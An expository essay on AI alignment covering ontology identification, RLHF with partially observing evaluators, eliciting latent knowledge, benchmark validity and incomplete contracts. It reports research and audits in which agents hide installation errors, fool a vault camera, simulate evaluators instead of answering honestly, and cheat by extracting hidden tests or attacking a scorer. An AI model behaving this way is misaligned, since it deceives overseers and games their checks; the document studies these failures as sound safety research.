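Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that the term "ontology identification problem" covers several problems, some harder than others. Heat is an easy case because it has a bridge law, a statement linking a property in one theory to a property in another. An agent that knows the law can translate a goal about heat into a goal about particles.

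Pain is harder to translate because no single physical property matches it, so a simple bridge law won't work. A person and a chimpanzee can both be in pain while different things happen in their brains, and the same may be true of two people. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, meaning that many different lower-level states can give rise to the same higher-level one. De Blanc's φ can still map any number of new states to the old state "in pain", but something has to determine which ones. Pärnpuu gives the example of an agent that knows only one of the gene combinations that produce blue eyes. If it has never met the others, it won't realise that its translation is incomplete. It can at least check by looking at people's eyes, whereas behaviour is a less reliable guide to pain.

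Pärnpuu considers incommensurability the hardest case. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued that one general theory may replace another without any logical relation between their concepts. Newton's and Einstein's theories both describe the motion of the planets well, but "mass" means something different in each. Pärnpuu concludes that the agent would need to understand the theories themselves, and that logic and further observations would not be enough.

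This seems too pessimistic about everyday goals. At 30 metres per second, the relativistic correction to a lorry's momentum is about five parts in a thousand trillion. The change of theory makes no practical difference to a goal about the mass of its cargo, whatever "mass" means. De Blanc's method also relies on two good models of one reality resembling each other. Incommensurability is a more serious obstacle if the goal refers to something that exists only in the old theory, such as an absolute time order for any two distant events.

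Designers may also fail to notice a bad translation. In a classification reproduced by Pärnpuu, Stuart Armstrong rates a large amount of noise in the utility function as the most dangerous result of an ontological crisis because it would be hard for people to detect. A function so scrambled that the AI cannot influence it at all is much less dangerous. In 2016, Pärnpuu thought engineers could still avoid the problem by adjusting their systems by hand, but he expected this to become harder as agents learned more and worked with less supervision.

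### Whether automatic translation needs information about values

Once the diamond maximizer knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, which its old goal does not settle. A carbon-14 atom has the usual six protons and forms the same bonds, but has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and eventually decays into nitrogen. Yudkowsky compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of a being that people should care about a great deal. If people redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, the new definition will either include or exclude chimpanzees, even if nobody disagrees about chimpanzees' brains. He suggests part of the problem may be purely formal, such as redefining carbon in a world with only one isotope.

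Some alignment researchers have argued that no fully automatic method can handle such cases safely. They imagine a procedure that reads a predictive model's internals and answers a question such as "Is the dog healthy?" People supply correct answers for a limited set of easy cases. The procedure must learn from these to answer yes in at least one case outside the set, without ever answering yes when the correct answer is no.

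Since the new yes answers are guaranteed to be correct, people can add those cases to the easy set and run the procedure again. If the procedure always succeeds, the set can keep growing until it covers every case, including strange ones where people would have to decide what they want "healthy" to mean. But the original answers concerned only plain facts about easy cases, so the researchers ask where the information about values came from. They suspect that no such procedure is possible.

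Their example is an operation that turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks normal, but the dog cannot digest any food on Earth and starves. A diamond is just as good after the same operation, and rotating either one does no harm. They argue that a system has to know what people value in dogs and in diamonds to know that mirroring matters only for dogs.

The researchers acknowledge that this is not a proof. Repeating the procedure may not cover every case. If the easy set starts with half of all cases and the rounds add 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, it never gets beyond 70%. More importantly, critics argued that a procedure can answer "ambiguous" and still be useful. Many questions have a definite answer that people cannot see, and people need the most help with those. A system that chooses plans could stick to those that clearly leave the dog healthy. The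 researchers reply that a procedure must understand people's values even to recognise which cases are ambiguous.

Carbon-14 and chimpanzees support the argument better than the dog does, because further facts may not settle what to do about them. Whether the dog can eat is a matter of fact, and most people would already refuse to call an animal healthy if it was bound to starve. A system that knew enough biology and understood the ordinary use of "healthy" might get this right. Cases like carbon-14 and chimpanzees make it unlikely that factual answers alone could extend a concept to every possible case. But a method that handles only the clear cases may need far less information about values than the argument suggests.

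The care robot could face both kinds of case. Whether the resident's hip hurts this afternoon has a definite answer, even if nobody else can observe it. Suppose, though, that a drug leaves her aware of the pain but no longer bothered by it. Even with a better model of her nerves, the robot could not work out whether that counts as keeping her comfortable, and it would have to ask her.

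## Training on the judgment of evaluators who cannot observe everything

The person who judges the care robot may be unable to find out whether the resident's hip hurts. This becomes a bigger problem when designers train the agent on people's judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, people compare pairs of outputs, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and the agent learns to maximise that reward. Designers don't have to define "comfortable", but evaluators can reward only what they perceive or infer, and the agent may have information they lack. Designers could try to train the agent to share that information, but they would then need a way to check its answers.

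### Feedback from partial observations

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches an agent when the evaluator sees only part of what happens. Write s for everything that happens during a task, o for the part she observes, and G(s) for the true return. She can't see s, so she considers what might have happened given o and averages the returns. Call this average G_obs(s). Her probability of preferring s to s′ is then

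1 / (1 + exp(−β[G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′)])),

where β is a positive number that measures how reliably she picks the option she rates higher. Standard RLHF assumes that she sees everything, so it treats G_obs as if it were G. If the same events always produce the same observations, then with enough comparisons it learns G_obs up to a constant and trains the agent to maximise that.

The evaluator can err in either direction. The overestimation error is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short. (When one is positive, the other is zero.) Write E⁺ and E⁻ for their averages under a given policy, J for the policy's true expected return, and J_obs for its expected return in the evaluator's estimation. Then

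J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing a policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that both E⁺ and J_obs are higher.
- *Overjustification* means that E⁻ is lower and J is lower too. The agent has paid too much to correct the evaluator's low opinion of it. For example, a doctoral student might spend a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was thorough, and leave no time to discuss what to do next.

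They prove that if RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly best over one that is, the selected policy has at least one of these faults. It has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so by the equation its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger, which requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only a log. The agent can try to install a package called CUDA with error messages visible, try to install it with error messages suppressed, or skip it. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. In one test, she considered these equally likely, and the installation worked half the time. The published error figures imply that a hidden failure is worth 6 points less than skipping, so after a hidden failure she overestimates the return by 0.5 × 6 = 3 points. Half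 the attempts fail, so the average overestimate, E⁺, is 1.5 points. In this test, standard RLHF taught the agent to hide its errors.

Making the evaluator more trusting or more suspicious may not help. In another example, the log shows no output for a package called NumPy whether it installs successfully or the agent skips it. The agent can also choose to produce a long log that proves success but annoys the evaluator. The best policy in both tests was to attempt the installation with the normal log. When the evaluator was 90% confident that no output meant success, RLHF taught the agent to skip the installation, because an attempt might have produced an error message. When she was only 10% confident, RLHF taught the agent to produce the long log.

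The care robot that could treat the resident's pain or silence her complaints fits the same scheme. As before, treatment works with probability 0.7. The daughter's estimate is 0.1 too low when treatment works and 0.1 too high when it fails.

| Action | J | E⁺ | E⁻ | J_obs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the pain | 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Silence the complaints | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Silencing the complaints is deceptive inflation. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because E⁻ and J both fall. That definition is broader than the name suggests, since it applies here even though the robot has explained nothing.

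These results depend on the evaluator not knowing the agent's policy. If she knew it exactly and reasoned perfectly, she could work out the expected return without watching anything, so J_obs would equal J. Lang and colleagues call that case unrealistic. They also acknowledge that their model assumes evaluators form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment, which real people don't do. Their tests used a simulated evaluator. For evidence from language models, they cite 2024 experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which deceptive behaviour emerged when evaluators had partial information or little time.

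Even if a designer gives the learning algorithm a model of the evaluator's beliefs, the evaluator's feedback may not be enough to determine what she wants. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so no comparison of logs can show how she would rate those two outcomes separately.

### The vault and its reporter

If the agent knows that it hid an error, the evaluator would like it to tell her. Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out the problem of getting it to do so in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an automated vault that protects a diamond. A learned model, the predictor, takes the vault camera's footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose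 predicted video people would rate highly.

People can't follow the more complicated sequences of actions. Such a sequence might swap the diamond for a fake or feed a false picture to the camera, and the video would look as good as if the diamond were safe. More cameras would help, but the owner would have to keep improving the monitoring as the security system found new ways to fool it.

The predictor seems to contain the missing information. To predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the theft, it probably has to represent the tampering in some way. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training the reporter to give the answers that the predictor's information supports, including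 about things the questioner can't observe.

The natural way to train the reporter is to start with easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can tell what happened and reward correct answers. The designers then hope that the reporter will also answer correctly in hard cases.

Suppose the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities. At least two reporters fit the training data. One, the *direct translator*, converts values of the predictor's variables into values of the person's variables. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the person has one for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The translator finds the points the diamond occupies and looks up which value they match.

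The other reporter is an *evaluation simulator*, which gives the answer its evaluator would judge correct. It works out what someone watching the predicted video would conclude. Christiano and colleagues call it the human simulator because the evaluator in the vault story is a person.

| What happens | What a viewer concludes | Direct translator | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Safe | Safe | Safe |
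| A thief takes it in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

Training covers only cases like those in the first two rows, where both reporters get full marks. If the people labeling the cases sometimes make mistakes, the simulator scores higher than the other reporter because it copies those mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to questions with clear answers. If someone replaces a chair with an identical one, the reporter shouldn't say the original chair is still there. They exclude cases like carbon-14, where people would have to decide what they mean. They want a training strategy that works however the predictor reasons. One of them plays the builder, who proposes a strategy, and another plays the breaker, who describes a possible situation in which it fails. The breaker doesn't have to show that the situation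 is likely.

### Training data that could expose a simulator

The first group of strategies looks for cases in which a simulator would give a wrong answer and lose reward.

A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the correct labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person might think of. The operator exploits one, while an observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer. The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a much more thorough person, who checks all hundred. This reporter would still miss an attack based on some fact about transistors that no human knows.

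The designers could use AI assistants to speed up science and help operators and labellers understand more. Even honest assistants may not close the gap. A neural network may gain some knowledge through gradient descent, the automatic procedure that adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors, with far fewer resources than people would need to gain it by reasoning and experiment. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that takes only slightly more resources than training the original system. Within that limit, a reporter could simulate the best-informed people available and still miss attacks that only the predictor understands.

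The most speculative proposal is to search directly for the change to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. People would adopt the new model and use it to label the cases. But the model that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", in which case people using it could label only the video itself. The same ontology mismatch arises for Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer. Christiano and colleagues also call the task of finding the correspondence between the two ontologies "ontology identification".

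### Penalties that could favour a translator

If two reporters behave identically in training, the designers could still prefer one for how it computes its answers. Christiano and colleagues consider five penalties meant to favor that reporter and find a counterexample to each.

| Penalise a reporter that | Why a simulator might lose | How a simulator might win |
|---|---|---|
| Is complex | It has to contain a whole model of the person | If the predictor is large enough, translation is even more complex |
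| Computes for a long time | It has to repeat the person's reasoning, while a translator can reuse the predictor's | The reasoning needed for the training cases may be easy |
| Relies on results the predictor computes late | It needs the finished video | The predictor may establish early on what people will believe |
| Works with many different predictors | It needs only the video, which any predictor supplies | It can check for the intended predictor and talk nonsense with any other |
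| Gives answers that don't fit together across cases | It considers each case separately | It can choose answers that pass whatever checks people apply |

In the third counterexample, a careful robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, the predictor can already establish that nobody will believe the diamond was stolen, though it may not yet have computed whether the theft will happen. A reporter trained to answer early could rely on the first result alone and report that the diamond is safe.

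The counterexample to penalising long computation is weaker. Nobody has shown that a simulator can always avoid the difficult reasoning, and a clever choice of training cases might make simulation require more computation than translation. Christiano and colleagues thought that consistency checks might increase translation's advantage, since a simulator would have to keep its answers consistent across a huge number of possible cases. They called their argument against these checks "very far from watertight".

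The counterexamples rule out a guarantee, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent would find. In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

Nearly five years later, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defined the problem but offered no solution. The paper uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs where circles represent facts about the environment, squares represent the agent's decisions, and diamonds represent the reward. Arrows show what depends on what, and an arrow into a decision means the agent has that information when it decides.

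For example, an agent might read weather reports that give the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and then answer the question "Was the sun shining?" Sunshine affects the measurements, so the diagram has arrows from sunshine to each of them. The designers have the same reports and no record of sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. The agent may be able to infer the answer, but the designers can't reward it directly for being right.

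Let Y be the variable in question and D the agent's answer. The answer is *truthful* if D equals the actual value of Y. It is *honest* if it is the agent's best guess, which means that for every other possible value ŷ,

P_A(Y = D | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | observations),

where P_A is the probability according to the agent's own model. Suppose a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. If they wrongly report a player offside and the referee repeats the call, the call is honest but not truthful. Another referee has perfect linesmen but believes they have taken bribes, and overrules a correct call. That is also honest and untruthful, but this time the fault lies in the referee's model of the world.

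Friedl and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently capable agent, honesty and truthfulness coincide when the agent's observations determine the answer. This result gives designers a reason to reward true answers. Even if the agent can't always be right, stating its best guess earns the most reward on average, as long as the evaluator knows the truth.

### What the theorems prove

The difficulty is that evaluators don't always know the truth. Friedl and colleagues consider an agent that labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and an engineer who checks the labels. The agent earns 1 point if its label matches the engineer's opinion and 0 if it doesn't. Their theorems are about *robustly capable* agents, which find a policy with the highest expected reward however the probabilities in their environment change.

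By Theorem 5.1, if the engineer makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the engineer's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Suppose the engineer passes 80% of programs with a certain feature, but only 30% of those programs are correct. The honest label, "incorrect", then earns 0.2 points on average, while "correct" earns 0.8. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer judged these programs accurately but recorded the wrong verdict one time in ten, "incorrect" would earn 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 and "correct" only 0.34.

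An agent can benefit from an evaluator's learnable mistakes only if it learns something about the evaluator. When agents in one test attacked the company Hugging Face, they seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to understand how the test's scorer worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

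Theorem 5.2 covers an engineer who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, for instance on code written to hide a subtle bug. It assumes a training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training cases, meaning that it could produce any of them as far as the designers know. Such a strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares two goals, "match the truth" and "match the engineer's verdict", which favour the same answers throughout training, so an agent with either goal does equally well. The goals favour different answers only on the code that fools the engineer.

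The same problem could arise on the care robot's trial ward. Suppose every patient there tells the nurse when something hurts, so her ratings are always right. One robot learns to report pain, and another learns to report what the nurse would conclude. Both give the same reports on the ward, so more ratings from there would not distinguish them. In the flat, the resident hides her pain, and the second robot reports that she is comfortable because the nurse would think so.

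Existing methods for obtaining honest forecasts don't remove this difficulty. Some scoring rules give a forecaster the highest expected payment for stating her true probabilities, but someone must learn the outcome to calculate the payment. Friedl and colleagues also point out that these rules apply to a forecaster who has fixed goals and expects to be paid. Designers, however, want an agent to be honest after training, when no reward depends on its answer.

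### Where the theorems leave room

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the designers describe the environment with the same set of variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them, so the difficulty arises even without ontology mismatch. If the robot had exactly the daughter's concept of pain, its training could still reward it for reporting what she would believe. A perfect translation between their models would therefore allow the robot to answer honestly but would not ensure that it did. When the models do differ, it may also be unclear what an honest answer would be, for example when a question is about a variable that matches nothing in the agent's model.

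Theorem 5.1 also holds only for environments in which the agent makes a single decision, the best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment, and the answer affects nothing except the reward, and for almost all rather than all of those. The condition on the answer's effects would fail if the daughter called a doctor whenever the robot reported pain. Under the theorem's definition, one dishonest answer makes an agent dishonest. The theorem therefore applies to an engineer with one rare but predictable blind spot, though the agent might mislead people only about that kind of code.

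Theorem 5.2 doesn't need those conditions, but its conclusion is weaker because it shows that training can produce a simulator without giving a probability. It also depends on indifference, so the paper's title is broader than its result. Training neural networks by gradient descent may favour some solutions over others, an effect known as inductive bias. If designers knew that their method favoured honest agents over simulators, the theorem would not apply to it. A method that examined the agent's internal computations might also distinguish two agents that behave identically in training. Christiano and colleagues considered penalties intended to do this.

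Theorem 5.1 is harder for either approach to avoid because it doesn't assume indifference. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, an honest agent earns less than the maximum training reward. Designers would have to correct the mistakes, change what they reward, or accept an agent with a lower score.

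## Why performance criteria stay informal and disputed

Designers can correct an evaluator's mistakes only if they can say what the right verdict would have been. This can be hard even in programming, where "solved" seems much clearer than "comfortable". In 2026, OpenAI found serious faults in two well-known tests of whether AI systems can solve programming problems, one of which it had recommended as a replacement for the other.

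### How a test suite decides that a problem is solved

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task begins with a report of a software problem that somebody later fixed. The AI system gets the text of the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code. It solves the task only if its code passes every test in two groups, which it never sees. The tests in one group fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while those in the other check that nothing else has broken.

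A software project's maintainers want the reported problem solved. The tests in SWE-bench are a proxy for this, and programmers wrote them to check one particular fix. When OpenAI examined the benchmark in 2024, it found that the tests were often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the report. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

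That did not remove the problem, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found that at least 59.4% of the tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details missing from the task description. For instance, one set of tests loads a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description didn't include. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a fix for three faults.

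The 138 tasks were ones that a good model had trouble with, so the figure of 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. That share of the 138 is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A system that solved every fair task and none of those 82 would score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

A system can still pass an unfair test if its training data included the answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that had introduced it. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix for some tasks. A higher score might therefore mean that a system programs better or has memorized more of the benchmark.

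OpenAI advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Later in the year it also audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

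Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that incomplete fixes passed. This may help explain why the best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks when only about 70% are sound. The models must therefore have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the total, either because the tests were lax or because the models guessed or remembered what the tests checked for.

The two audits also differ in how they describe tests that check for features the task description doesn't mention. In February, OpenAI called such tests too wide. In the later audit, it put these tasks under "underspecified prompts", faulting the description instead of the test. Engineers can agree that a score is wrong in such cases but disagree about whether to narrow the test or add detail to the description.

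### Construct validity

Social scientists have long had to measure constructs, which are abstractions that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, socioeconomic status or a teacher's effectiveness. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) recommends their methods to computer scientists. To measure a construct, a researcher has to assume how it relates to things that can be observed, and the measurement is only as good as that assumption. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is said to measure.

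A measure is reliable if the same input gives much the same result each time. Jacobs and Wallach mention an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model gave 6 points out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. But a perfectly reliable measure can still be invalid. Some American hospitals used software to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs, assuming that patients who need more care cost more. Because Black patients had less access to care, they had cost less than equally ill white patients. Black patients made up only 18% of those one such program selected.

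Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity. For a coding benchmark, they might lead to questions like these:

| Aspect | Question about a coding score |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible to programmers? |
| Content validity | Do the tests cover the reported problem, and nothing irrelevant? |
| Convergent validity | Do expert reviewers rank the systems in a similar order? |
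| Discriminant validity | Does the score partly measure memory of published fixes? |
| Predictive validity | Do systems with high scores write code that needs fewer repairs later? |
| Hypothesis validity | Do scores fall on problems that are known to be harder? |
| Consequential validity | What do developers do differently because of the score? |

No single answer makes a benchmark valid or invalid. Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and as something people have to argue for. Knox and colleagues' checks for reward functions address some of the same questions, but they test whether a reward agrees with preferences that nearly everyone shares. Construct validity also covers cases where people aren't sure what they mean.

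### How well language-model benchmarks do

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts read the articles and found that 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure. The reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about 41% of the articles had a widely accepted definition. Of all the articles, 53.4% gave some evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

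Fewer than one in ten of the benchmarks used complete tasks from real work. Many reused exams or older benchmarks, which can introduce unintended assumptions. For example, a mathematics exam written for students without calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model that does well on it may still fail with larger numbers.

These figures describe what researchers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its designers never argued that it was. Most articles had only one main reviewer. For 46 articles that two people reviewed, the agreement score averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is about what chance would produce. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

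*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) instead compares benchmarks with one another, checking how similarly 56 of them rank 53 models. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should produce similar rankings, and a bias benchmark should agree less with one for reasoning.

Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly in how they ranked models. For capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning, rankings often agreed as closely across concepts as within them. BBQ-accuracy, which is supposed to measure bias, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. It is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

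Low agreement between the two benchmarks may mean that one is bad, or that both are good measures of different things that people call by the same name, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. Correlations alone can't show which explanation is right, so someone has to read the tasks and say what they take "bias" to mean.

### Three time horizons for one model

The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was about what should count as completing a task. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon on software tasks, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed part of a hidden test suite, and in another it extracted hidden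 source code that gave away the expected answer.

The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A model's measured success rate can depend on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 3/10 if cheating counts as failure, 3/6 if the evaluator discards those runs, and 7/10 if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's 50% horizon under the first rule, exactly at it under the second, and well within it under the third.

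METR usually counts cheating as failure, which suits a user who wants the work done within the rules. A program that merely returns the expected answers is no more useful to a manager who asked for a working one than an unfinished program would be. But this rule measures what the model does when given a task, which may be less than it could do, since it might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating.

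An evaluator who discards the runs in which the model cheated measures how well it performs when it doesn't cheat, and treats cheating as no evidence of whether it could have solved the task. This is reasonable if the model cheats as often on tasks it could have solved as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when a task is too hard, discarding those runs removes many likely failures and makes the model look better than it is. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

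The most generous rule implies that only the result matters. That may make sense to someone worried about what a model could achieve by any means, including breaking into the system that tests it. It makes little sense for the manager, because a model that finds the answer to a week-long task in a hidden file hasn't shown that it can do the task.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. One problem is a lack of data. Only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. More long tasks would narrow the intervals, and clearer instructions might reduce the cheating. But as long as models cheat at all, METR cannot settle which rule to use by collecting more data, because the rules measure different things.

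METR still had to reach a verdict, so it relied informally on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and it did not believe the model could fully automate AI research. This approach seems sensible, but it means the official-looking number contributed little to the conclusion.

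### The same model in two harnesses

A score can depend on the rules of the test even when nobody cheats. A harness is the software that passes a model its inputs, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

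The Standard harness compares models from different companies more fairly because they all get the same help. A customer using Astra through OpenAI's own service, with those memory features switched on, may care more about the other score. Both scores are valid, but many reports mistakenly compared across them when they set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the lower figure came from the Standard harness and that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison.

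### Concepts that people understand differently

Better tests could settle many of the complaints about SWE-bench, since hardly anyone would defend rejecting a correct fix because of a function's name. Other disputes would remain even if the tests were perfect. In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie called some concepts "essentially contested", and Jacobs and Wallach apply the term to fairness. They mean that people understand fairness in several ways, which depend on the context and sometimes conflict.

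The main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. Journalists showed that, among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk more often than white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that the label meant the same for both groups, because the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend. Each side's figures were correct under its own precise definition of fairness.

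In general, no program can meet both definitions. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, t the share of those reoffenders whom the program labels high risk, and f the share of everyone else whom it labels high risk. The proportion of high-risk labels that turn out to be right is then

pt / [pt + (1 − p)f].

If t and f are the same for both groups but p differs, so does this proportion, unless the program never labels anyone wrongly. Take two groups of 100 people, with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2:

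| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 40 | 16 |
| Others labelled high risk | 10 | 16 |
| High-risk labels that are right | 80% | 50% |

The groups have equal error rates, but the label is much less trustworthy for group B. Evening out the bottom row would make the error rates unequal. More accurate records of who reoffends would not tell anyone which kind of equality to prefer. (COMPAS has a measurement problem as well, since an arrest is a poor proxy for a crime.)

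Jacobs and Wallach conclude that arguments over formulas are often arguments over values. People who share an understanding of fairness but disagree about how to calculate it can examine each other's assumptions. If they understand fairness differently, the mathematics can hide the disagreement, particularly from defendants who might have a view on it. The same goes for many of the concepts in Bean and colleagues' review, such as harmlessness, and for comfort, if the care robot's resident wants the window open and her daughter wants it shut.

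Even when people dispute what a concept means, some measures of it are better than others. The hospital software was a bad measure of the need for care by almost anyone's understanding of need.

### Terms that a court cannot check

People who agree completely about what they want may still be unable to write it as a rule that someone else can apply. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. A complete contract would specify what the hired person receives for every action in every possible situation. Economists and lawyers consider such contracts practically impossible because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and some facts are "non-contractible", meaning that the parties can't observe them or a court can't verify them at a reasonable cost.

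Both parties to a contract may know a fact that neither can prove in court. Suppose a care company promises that its robot will handle a resident gently. The resident and the company's technician may both see that the robot is rough with her, but if it leaves no bruises and keeps no record, neither can prove it to a judge. Benchmark tests can likewise miss a problem that everyone involved recognizes. The maintainers of a software project might all agree that a fix works but is too tangled to accept, yet a test suite that checks only what the program does would pass it.

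Better instruments can help more when a criterion is hard to observe than when its meaning is disputed. A camera in the flat would show how the robot handles the resident. It would also cost money and take away much of her privacy, so she might reasonably prefer a contract that doesn't cover how the robot handles her.

Gaps in an objective also affect the terms that are easy to check. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on people who have several tasks, only some of them measurable. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test results, they will spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so the school may do better to pay a fixed salary. Similarly, the designer of an AI agent should sometimes weaken or leave out a perfectly measurable reward because it draws effort away from something that can't be measured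 as well. A self-driving car with a strong reward for speed may stop making room for other drivers.

People can work under incomplete contracts because outside rules and customs fill in much of what the contracts omit. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine someone hired to carry boxes across a room under a contract that mentions only boxes. If a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, because she knows that a court and her employer would fault her for breaking it and she would think it wrong herself. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. Adding a penalty for breaking vases would not be enough, since the boxes might contain medical supplies that injured people need at once, or the vase might be sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore suspect that any robust solution will need agents that can consult outside rules and customs, as people do.

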